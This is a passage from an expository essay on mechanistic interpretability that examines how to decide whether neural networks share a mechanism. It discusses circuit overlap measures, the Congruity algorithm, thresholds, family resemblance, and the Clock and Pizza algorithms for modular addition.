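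The 0.211 should also be compared with 0.141, the score that Makou and colleagues calculated circuits of these sizes would get by chance. The copying circuits were about twice as large as the others, so one of each could not have scored much above 0.5 together even if the larger had contained the smaller. The transfer test is much clearer than the overlap score, though a control this simple can't show that the method would detect every real difference in a large model. On the copying task, the method could also have missed advantages smaller than one or two percentage points, or specialisation inside a single component.

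Other studies have found that circuits with more structural overlap do not always function more alike. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) compares circuits for simple operations on strings. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting had Jaccard indices of 0.36 to 0.42, compared with 0.20 to 0.30 for most pairs, but they did worse at each other's tasks than other circuits did.

Checking whether one circuit can do another's job is better than counting shared parts, but it can overstate how alike they are. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) found that a very large circuit for naming a word's category also worked moderately well on subject-verb agreement and a gender-bias task, probably because of its size. The test can also leave too many connections on. When Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of the selected components, the shared core's accuracy was between 51% and 99%,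 compared with between 12% and 62% when they kept only the selected connections.

### Comparing sets of implementations

If one network can have many circuits, comparing a single circuit from each of two networks may be the wrong approach. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva propose comparing interpretations by their full sets of implementations. An implementation is any network or circuit that the interpretation correctly describes at a chosen level of detail. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have exactly the same implementations, just as two program specifications are equivalent if every program that meets one also meets the other.

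It isn't enough for the sets to share a member. Any two algorithms for the same task would meet that standard, because a network could run both side by side and average their answers.

For the approximate version, Sun and Toneva use the Hausdorff distance between the two interpretations' sets of implementations. This is the largest distance from any implementation of either interpretation to the nearest implementation of the other. The interpretations are approximately equivalent, with tolerance ε, if this distance is less than ε, so every implementation of either one must have a close neighbour among the implementations of the other.

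Suppose implementations are points on a line. The first interpretation has implementations at 0, 1 and 2, and the second has them at 0.1, 1.1 and 2.1. The Hausdorff distance between the two sets is 0.1. If the second interpretation also has an implementation at 5, the distance rises to 3, because the first interpretation's nearest implementation is at 2. Like the worst case in approximate causal abstraction, this measure can depend entirely on one outlier.

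Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence with an algorithm called Congruity. It needs only the two networks and works without a description of what either is doing.

1. Make variants of each network by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. These should share the original's interpretation.
2. Run the networks on the same inputs and record their activations.
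3. Check whether a version of network 1 is closer to another version of network 1 than to a version of network 2. Closeness means how well a linear map can turn each set of activations into the other.
4. Repeat the check from network 2's side.
5. Do this many times. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of checks in which each network is closer to its own kind. The score is 1 − |*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1|.

If the two networks share an interpretation, a version of network 1 should be as likely to be closer to network 2 as to other versions of network 1. The share of versions closer to their own network is then 0.5 for both networks, and the score is 1. If every version is closer to its own network, both shares are 1 and the score is 0. Shares of 0.75 give a score of 0.5.

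The score can also be high when the two sets of versions look nothing alike. Suppose the versions of network 1 are nearly identical, while those of network 2 are scattered around them, each further from the others than from the versions of network 1. Then *p*₁ is 1 and *p*₂ is 0, and the score is again 1. Reporting *p*₁ and *p*₂ separately would reveal the difference.

The choice of variants matters more, because the definition covers all implementations, but changing a few unimportant components produces only networks close to the original. Two seeds could use the same mechanism and still score near 0 if retraining changes the activations more than these small edits do. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the permitted changes determine the level at which the algorithm compares interpretations.

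### What the bounds establish

Sun and Toneva also try to prove that similar representations go with equivalent interpretations. Their results use these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *d*(interp) | Hausdorff distance between the two sets of implementations |
| *d*(repr) | Error when predicting each network's activations linearly from the other's |
| κ₁, κ₂ | Largest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation |
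| δ₁, δ₂ | Error when predicting a network's output linearly from each layer, and each layer from the output |
| Δ | Largest difference between the two networks' outputs |
| ω | How much the activations leave out about the measured part of a circuit |
| *L* | How much a small change in a circuit can change its activations |

The upper bound is

*d*(interp) ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + 2ω + *d*(repr) + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ.

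The bound assumes that all these quantities are finite, and that at least one implementation of the second interpretation has well-behaved activations when built in the first network's architecture. If every term on the right is small, the interpretations must be close. But κ₁ and κ₂ are small only for detailed interpretations. Suppose both are 1 and the other terms add up to 0.2. The bound then allows a distance of 2.2, more than twice the largest difference between two implementations of a single interpretation. Even a perfect match between activations would establish very little about an interpretation as broad as "it detects the repeated name".

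The lower bound is

*d*(interp) ≥ (*d*(repr) − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (*L* + 1).

This is meant to show that very different activations imply different interpretations, but under the stated assumptions it appears never to rule anything out. A lemma in the paper's appendix shows that *d*(repr) can't exceed δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ, so the right-hand side is never above zero. This is because the assumption about δ makes every layer nearly a linear function of the output. Two networks with nearly the same output must then have layers that are nearly linear functions of each other, whatever algorithms they use.

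The paper describes representation similarity as necessary and sufficient for equivalence, a claim that seems too strong. The main evidence for Congruity is therefore how well it does in experiments.

### Six algorithms and two model families

The cleanest experiment used networks with known algorithms. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and then run a check, such as whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates. One of them replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list, then checks whether any count appears twice.

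For each algorithm, they trained 100 transformers of varying depth and width to match its internal steps. All 600 were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, and it averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting algorithms and the other two. The score therefore detected a partial similarity that an all-or-nothing test would have missed. The sorting algorithms would count as one mechanism under a threshold below 0.43, but not under a higher one.

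The next experiment compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the Mary-and-John task. Earlier studies had found that circuits were similar within each family but differed between the two. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by altering heads outside its known circuit, then compared the variants' activations on 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 between them.

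Pythia-160M scored unexpectedly high with GPT-2 medium, as did Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva don't know why, but suggest that the heads that copy the name may be subtly similar.

This result is hard to interpret even without the exceptions. Models in one family share their training data and much of their design, so their activations might be similar for reasons unrelated to how they do the task. To tell whether the similarity comes from a shared mechanism or a shared family, someone would need models from one family with different mechanisms, or models from different families with the same mechanism. The variants were also much less diverse than in the first experiment, where the 100 transformers for each algorithm had different architectures.

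Sun and Toneva conclude that Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8b are equivalent on this task, and that interpreting the smaller one would therefore be enough. But Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia-160M lacked the duplicate-token heads that the larger models had. This difference may not matter at a coarse level of description, but it would matter to someone planning to switch off those heads.

A third experiment compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it identifies parts of speech. Sun and Toneva expected the two to be most alike for tokens that depend on grammar. Congruity was higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation than for the control, which covered all kinds of tokens and had a congruity of 0.48.

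### Three networks and a tolerance

Another problem with any standard that has a tolerance is that sameness may not be transitive. Suppose two mechanisms count as the same if the distance between them is at most 0.1. If the mechanisms of networks A and B are 0.08 apart, those of B and C are also 0.08 apart, and those of A and C are 0.15 apart, then A and B have the same mechanism, and so do B and C, but A and C do not.

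The measurements are sound. Sun and Toneva prove that their distance between activations obeys the triangle inequality, so A and C can be at most 0.16 apart, which is still above the tolerance. The quicksort example has the same problem, and here a chain of ten such steps could cover a distance of up to 0.8.

The base rate depends on which network is the reference. If B is the reference, all three networks have the mechanism, for a base rate of 100%, but if A is the reference, only two of the three do. Someone counting mechanisms could group A with B and count C separately, or group B with C and count A separately, and there is no basis in the data for choosing between these groupings.

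Researchers can avoid some of this problem by choosing a reference network before they see the distances and reporting the result as similarity to that network. They could also require every pair in a group to fall within the tolerance, although this still permits both groupings here. The problem disappears only when the networks form tight clusters with clear gaps between them. If every distance within a cluster is below 0.1 and every distance between clusters is above 0.5, any threshold between those values gives the same groups.

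### How to justify a threshold

A threshold is probably best justified when there is a wide gap between the scores for same and different mechanisms, because its exact value then hardly matters. Makou and colleagues found such a gap in their small transformers, which scored near 0.8 when they followed the same rule and near 0.2 when they followed different ones. But the same threshold does not work for other networks. A threshold of 0.5 would sort those transformers correctly, but repeated searches of Pythia-1.4b score below it, so each search would be counted as finding a different mechanism in the same network.

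Overlap above chance is a much weaker justification. It shows that two circuits share more than random circuits do, which is also true of circuits for unrelated tasks that depend on the same MLP blocks.

Researchers can instead calibrate a threshold on networks whose mechanisms they know, as Sun and Toneva did with their six algorithms. But the same score may mean something different in the networks they want to study. In the hand-built transformers, a score of 0.43 indicated that algorithms shared a major step, while in GPT-2 a comparison meant only as a control scored 0.48.

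With good calibration, a threshold may be unnecessary. Suppose a pair of networks scores 0.45. If 12% of pairs known to share a mechanism score between 0.4 and 0.5, compared with only 3% of pairs known to have different mechanisms, this score multiplies the odds of a shared mechanism by 4. Under a threshold of 0.5, it would have counted as evidence against a shared mechanism, and under a threshold of 0.4, it would have counted the same as a score of 0.9.

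Sometimes the purpose of a comparison determines how much mismatch is acceptable. An engineer who can accept a 2% failure rate when moving an intervention to another model has a reason to set the tolerance at 2%. This works for causal overlap, which is measured in effects on the output, but a Jaccard index of 0.6 can't be converted into a failure rate in this way.

### Inferences from a partial match

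Causal overlap is the most useful measure for choosing between explanations, as long as they predict different results for the interventions used. Suppose researchers test whether a network uses the first parity algorithm, and its output matches that algorithm's on 99 of 100 random swaps. Under the exact standard, this is a failure. But if the network does use the algorithm, with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of error on each swap, it has a 9% chance of making exactly one error in 100. If it uses the other parity algorithm, it should match the first on only about half of the swaps, and 99 matches would be practically impossible. If every source input had reversed all three bits, the two algorithms would have predicted the same results, and even a perfect score would not have favoured either one.

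Structural overlap is little help here because it varies so much with the search method and the general-purpose parts. Representational overlap may be more informative, but two different algorithms for the same task receive the same inputs and produce the same outputs, so their activations are likely to be somewhat similar.

Approximate overlap is better suited than the exact standard to predictions about an untested network, because researchers can count how many tested networks reach a threshold score. Even if the threshold is arbitrary, they can use that count to predict the next network's score, but they can use it to predict the network's mechanism only if they have calibrated the score.

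Anyone carrying an intervention over from one network to another needs to know how large the errors can be, and an average may hide this. Two networks might respond identically to a change on 99% of prompts and oppositely on the other 1%. If the change is meant to block dangerous requests, that 1% could contain all the prompts that matter. The worst-case distance in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* would reveal the problem, at least for the interventions it covers. Errors can also accumulate when researchers carry an intervention from network A to B and then from B to C. Finding the matching circuit in another model does not make that circuit safe to remove, since ablating one task's components did about as much damage to other tasks in Li and Subramani's experiments.

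Approximate overlap is least useful for inferring that a mechanism absent from one network is also absent from another. Two networks can have almost identical activations and still differ in some small part that matters. In the group-multiplication networks, the terms the computation depended on made up only about a tenth of the variance in the hidden neurons. Makou and colleagues found that the information distinguishing common from rare words occupied 12 to 32 dimensions, out of as many as 2,048. If a harmful mechanism accounted for 0.5% of the variance in a model's activations, either of two models could have it without the other, even if they matched perfectly on the remaining 99.5%.

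## Family resemblance as the standard of sameness

Researchers who can't justify a threshold on any single measure can instead compare many properties. Under the family-resemblance standard, two mechanisms are of the same kind if they share enough properties from a cluster, with no single property required.

The term "family resemblance" comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who asked in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) what all games have in common. Many have winners and losers, but a child's game of throwing a ball against a wall doesn't, and ring-a-ring-a-roses doesn't take skill as chess does. He found no property that all games share, only overlapping similarities, like the build, eye colour and gait that relatives share in different combinations.

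A standard this relaxed can admit almost any network. Suppose a cluster has five properties and any three are enough for membership. Two members might then share only one property. Of the 32 possible combinations, 16 include at least three properties, so if each property occurred independently in half of all networks, half of the networks would belong to the family by chance. A researcher could also choose the five properties to fit the networks already studied.

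The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed a related but stricter idea for scientific kinds such as species. In his account, a kind is a cluster of properties that some cause keeps together. Robins tend to share a red breast, a song and a way of building nests because they interbreed and have common ancestors. An albino robin lacks the red breast but is still a robin.

The cause matters because it lets us infer some properties from others. Suppose half of all networks contain a cause that gives each property a 90% chance of appearing, and in the other half the chance is 10%. A network with three of the properties then has about a 90% chance of having a fourth, compared with 50% for a network we know nothing about. If the properties were independent, having the first three would not change the chance of having the fourth. Researchers can therefore test a proposed family by checking whether its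 properties predict one another in networks they did not use to draw up the list.

### Five ways for circuits to correspond

The fullest account of this kind for language models is in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. Trott starts from the fact that neuroscientists generalise about types of brain cell even though no two brains are alike. They do this by comparing the cells' function, connections, gene expression and activity over time. He proposes five axes along which circuits in two models might correspond:

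- *Functional:* they do the same job, so that knocking out either one changes its model's behaviour in a similar way.
- *Developmental:* they form at similar points in training.
- *Positional:* they are in similar places, either in absolute terms (layer 3) or relative to the model's depth (halfway through).
- *Relational:* they interact with other components in similar ways.
- *Configurational:* they have a similar geometry, for example by occupying similar regions of the space of possible weights.

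Trott thinks function is probably the only axis on which two circuits must match. Matches on the other axes make it more plausible that the circuits are the same, but he doesn't require them. This makes his account stricter than pure family resemblance, which has no required properties.

His main example is the induction head, the attention head in an induction circuit that finds what followed the current token the last time it appeared. Researchers have found induction heads with the same function in models of various sizes. The heads form at similar points in training and at similar relative depths, and they work with an earlier head that attends to the previous token. The configurational axis is the only one for which Trott knows of no research. The relational match is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because the usual definition of an induction circuit already includes the earlier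 head.

Trott also suggests why these heads might recur. They operate on sequences of tokens, the units a language model processes, and checking what followed a token the last time it appeared is an obvious way to predict what comes next. This could be part of the cause that Boyd's account requires, since an induction head would help any model trained on text that repeats itself. It doesn't explain as clearly why the heads form at similar depths.

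### Heads that look one token back

Trott applied his axes to a simpler component, the 1-back head, which attends from each token to the one before it. He used nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters) and examined each network at 16 points in training. He gave the networks sentences from ten English stories and measured the average share of each head's attention that went to the preceding token.

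In all four model sizes, strong 1-back attention appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to the highest-scoring heads in all the networks accounted for 95% of the variance. Larger models developed 1-back attention slightly earlier and more steeply, and reached a higher peak. The layers where it appeared were much less consistent. In the smallest model, 1-back heads tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed, and across sizes there was only some tendency for 1-back attention to peak in the middle layers.

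The agreement about timing is probably real, but it may be weaker than the correlations suggest. The curves correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of the same size and at 0.95 between sizes. Two curves that stay flat and then rise once will correlate strongly even if they rise at somewhat different times. Most of the 16 checkpoints also came at or before step 1,000, so the study could measure later timing only coarsely. The higher peaks in larger models may partly reflect having more heads, because the best of 384 heads in Pythia-410M will tend to score higher than the best of 24 in Pythia-14M.

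More importantly, Trott did not test what these heads do for the model's predictions. He calls his measure "purely behavioral" and acknowledges that establishing a head's function would take a causal intervention. Function is the one axis his account requires, so the study shows that similar-looking heads recur but does not yet show that the same mechanism recurs.

### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition is a harder case because researchers disagree about whether the networks use one algorithm or two. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59. They described two algorithms, both of which start by placing the numbers around a circle.

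The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. This requires multiplying quantities that depend on *a* by quantities that depend on *b*, which a transformer can do with attention.

The Pizza algorithm instead averages the two points, which gives their midpoint. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2. The midpoint of 12 and 4 lies in the same direction but closer to the centre, and the midpoint of 10 and 6 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and every such pair has its midpoint on the line through 2 and 8. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network can determine the sum from the line the midpoint is on. Treating opposite directions alike requires only an absolute value, which ReLU neurons can easily compute.

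The Pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers are directly opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. If *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the two algorithms give an answer *c* these scores:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in the Pizza score shrinks to zero as the numbers approach opposite points. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles with different speeds, because numbers opposite on one circle may be close together on another.

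Zhong and colleagues compared a transformer with ordinary attention to one whose attention they had fixed at a constant value.

| Measurement | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity (how similarly the scores respond to changes in the representations of *a* and *b*) | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance (low if the correct answer's score depends on *a* − *b*) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
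| Accuracy when only three circles remain | 91.4% | 100% |

The first network behaved like a Pizza and the second like a Clock. When the researchers isolated one circle at a time in the first network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula explained 75%. The formulas overlap so much that the Clock formula should explain about 8/π², or 81%, of the variance even in a perfect Pizza. A good fit to one formula is therefore weak evidence unless the other fits much worse.

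The researchers then varied the strength of attention between these two extremes. Networks tended to be Pizzas when attention was weak and Clocks when it was strong, possibly with hybrids in between. This comparison covered only networks that arranged the numbers in clean circles. These made up 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones.

The Pizza was already a family of circuits in one sense. Zhong and colleagues define it by the factor in its scores that depends on *a* − *b*, not by a particular circuit, because they could show that a wide range of circuits would produce that factor.

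### Do Clocks exist?

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' claim that the Clock does not arise in practice depends on a model of the neurons in a network's first layer. In this model, each neuron adds a wave in *a* to a wave in *b*:

cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + ψ)

The phases φ and ψ determine where the waves peak. If they are equal, the sum can be rewritten as

2 cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ),

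so the strength of the neuron's response depends on *a* − *b*, as in a Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that a group of neurons with matching phases represents each pair of numbers by its midpoint, up to scaling. If the phases are independent, the group keeps track of both positions on the circle, and the possible pairs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A Clock does not occur in either case.

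Matching phases are the kind of cause Boyd had in mind because they explain why several properties of Pizzas occur together, including symmetric gradients and scores that depend on *a* − *b*. The architecture partly explains why the phases match. A network that adds its representations of *a* and *b* before doing anything else has to treat them alike, so their phases match, while a network that receives them side by side can learn independent phases. This shared cause supports treating Pizzas as a family better than a list of their properties would.

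To test their account, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. They then measured how far apart the distributions of these pairs were for different architectures. Transformers with constant attention were 0.02 to 0.03 from those with ordinary attention, while both were about 0.2 from the networks that received *a* and *b* side by side.

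But on Zhong and colleagues' gradient measure, the distance between the two kinds of transformer was 0.78, which the paper itself labels a very strong difference. Distances for different properties aren't directly comparable, and many individual transformers of the two kinds overlapped on this measure. Still, the two groups clearly differ in a property that researchers had used to tell Clocks from Pizzas. Some neurons in the ordinary-attention networks also had a term that depended directly on the sum, as expected in a Clock. The evidence that these networks are mostly Pizzas is good, but it doesn't show that attention makes no difference.

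The choice of properties can also change how researchers classify other networks. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained fully connected networks to add modulo 31 using many training procedures. All the procedures that produced a delayed jump in test accuracy led to the same wave-based computation. Distance irrelevance was about 0.98 under nearly all of these procedures, so the networks would count as Clocks by Zhong and colleagues' measure. But these networks received *a* and *b* side by side, the arrangement in which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found tori.

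Later papers have not settled on one description of the Clock and Pizza. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) presents them as distinct solutions that different architectures reach. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) cites them as evidence of multiple solutions, but also cites a later paper as having unified all known algorithms for the task.

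### A discovery or a coarser description?

That unification is an abstract algorithm that McCracken and colleagues call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The original theorem lets us replace one calculation with several smaller ones. For example, each number from 0 to 11 has a unique pair of remainders on division by 3 and by 4. To add 10 and 9 modulo 12, we can add their remainders separately, which gives 1 modulo 3 and 3 modulo 4. Only 7 has both remainders, so the answer is 7.

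This doesn't work for a prime such as 59, which has no smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks do something similar with approximate groups of numbers. At each speed, the neurons raise the scores of the numbers close to the right answer on a circle arranged for that speed. The wrong answers close to it differ from speed to speed, so only the right answer scores highly at every speed.

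They prove that a few speeds are usually enough. With *m* speeds chosen at random, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δ*m* with probability at least ρ if

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For a 90% chance that the right answer leads by more than a tenth of the maximum score, five speeds are enough when *n* = 59 and nine when *n* = 5,900. In trained networks, the number of speeds also grew roughly with the logarithm of *n*.

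Two other results show that the description has some content. McCracken and colleagues replaced neurons with the waves their account predicts, and the networks usually stayed accurate. With *n* = 66, which does have smaller factors, networks tended to use speeds that gave exact remainders. But networks with one hidden layer and no learned representations of the numbers use about *n*/2 speeds, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

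McCracken and colleagues treat the Clock and the Pizza as versions of their abstract algorithm, so their account is compatible with the existence of two circuits. They use "algorithm" for the strategy of the whole network, whereas earlier researchers used it for the computation at a single speed. Zhong and colleagues' claim that there are two algorithms and McCracken and colleagues' claim that there is one could therefore both be true.

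So the abstract algorithm is a coarser description that also led to some discoveries. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues deny that Clocks arise in practice, and only that claim really conflicts with the earlier account.

McCracken and colleagues place the solution that the networks share at the neuroscientist David Marr's computational level, which concerns what problem a system solves. But combining approximate remainders is a way of solving the problem, so the solution probably belongs at least partly at Marr's algorithmic level, which concerns how a system solves it.

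### Choosing a level of detail

Philosophers have had a similar argument about minds. A kind is multiply realized if different physical systems can produce it in different ways. Hunger was a popular example because humans and octopuses both seem to get hungry despite having very different brains. In *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999), William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued that such examples often combine a coarse description of the mental state with a fine description of the brain. Human and octopus hunger also differ when described in as much detail as the brains, and the brains may have something relevant in common when described as coarsely as hunger.

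In modular addition, Pizza and Clock networks differ in the details of their behaviour as well as in their mechanisms, since the scores in a Pizza depend on *a* − *b* and those in a Clock don't. We make the same mistake here if we say only that both networks add correctly but describe their circuits down to the phases. Different mechanisms then seem to produce the same behaviour. If we describe both behaviour and mechanism coarsely, the networks add correctly by combining waves of different speeds, and much of the apparent diversity disappears.

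Even after matching the levels of detail, we still have to decide which differences matter. In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro argue that two systems realize a kind in different ways only if they differ in how they do what makes them members of that kind. For example, a corkscrew with two levers removes corks differently from one that the user just pulls, but painting either of them red doesn't create another way to do it.

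By this test, multiplying and taking an absolute value would be different ways to add, so a real Clock and a real Pizza would count as multiple realization. Two Pizzas with different speeds probably wouldn't. A result from Sager and colleagues is less clear. By changing how training adjusted each neuron, they increased the effective number of neurons in the first layer's circuit from 154 to 254 out of 256 without changing the algorithm. That seems more like using more neurons for the same method than changing the method, but it also changed how well the network withstood damage.

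In *Mechanisms and Natural Kinds* (2009), Carl Craver argued that Boyd's underlying cause can't by itself settle where one kind ends and another begins, because we first have to decide when two causes are the same. Any two mechanisms differ when described in enough detail, and even very different ones are alike when described abstractly enough. He concluded that human interests partly determine where to draw the line. Matching phases raise the same problem. They match exactly in networks that add the two representations first, but only roughly in transformers, so someone has to decide how closely they must match to count as the same.

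Biological circuits show how much variation a family can contain. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder (2004) simulated over 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit that produces a rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters, varying the strengths of the connections and the properties of the cells. About 2% produced a realistic rhythm, and some of these had almost indistinguishable activity despite very different settings. All the versions had the same basic wiring, so they count as one mechanism or many depending on how much detail the description includes.

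Members of such a family need not resemble a typical member. Earlier work on model neurons, also co-authored by Marder, found that averaging the settings of several models with the same behaviour could produce a model that behaved differently. A researcher who describes a family by its average network could therefore be describing a network that lacks the family's shared behaviour.

### What belonging to a family supports

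The main objection to using family resemblance to choose between rival explanations is that a loose family can include both of them. McCracken and colleagues' abstract algorithm covers both the Clock and the Pizza, for example, so finding it in other networks favours neither. Trott's functional requirement doesn't help, because rival explanations of a network usually attribute the same function to it. A network's membership in the family is evidence only against explanations outside the family, such as the idea that the network has memorised a table of sums.

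A network's individual properties can be more informative than its membership in the family. For example, Zhong and colleagues used symmetric gradients to rule out the Clock. Researchers should therefore report which properties each network has, not just how many networks belong to the family. If the properties have a common cause, researchers can also use other networks to learn which properties occur together. Finding some of these in the network they want to explain would then be evidence for the rest, though measuring the rest directly would usually be better.

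Family resemblance is more useful for predicting what an untested network will contain, as long as the prediction is broad enough. We can reasonably expect a new language model to have induction heads, because it will also be trained to predict text that repeats itself. We have less reason to predict which layer they will be in. Predictions also depend on which networks the researchers counted. Zhong and colleagues' finding that Clocks and Pizzas dominate applies to the one-third of their one-layer transformers that had clean circles, so it provides little evidence of how common either is among the rest.

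An intervention that works on one member of a family may not work on another. Keeping only three circles left the network with ordinary attention at 100% accuracy but reduced the other network to 91.4%. Even networks with the same algorithm can respond differently. Sager and colleagues found that networks that spread the computation over more neurons coped better with random deletions, while those with smaller circuits learned subtraction about twice as fast after learning addition. Similarly, in later experiments by Marder's group, the stomach rhythm of crabs usually survived moderate warming but broke down differently in different animals at more extreme temperatures.

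The standard is weakest for inferring that a mechanism is absent. Since no property is required, failing to find one of them doesn't rule out membership. In the earlier example with five properties, a researcher would have to exclude 16 different combinations, and excluding them all in one network would be little evidence about another, which might have a different combination. Researchers can infer much more when they know what causes the properties. For example, any network that adds its representations of *a* and *b* before doing anything else must have symmetric gradients, so they can rule out a Clock in it without searching.
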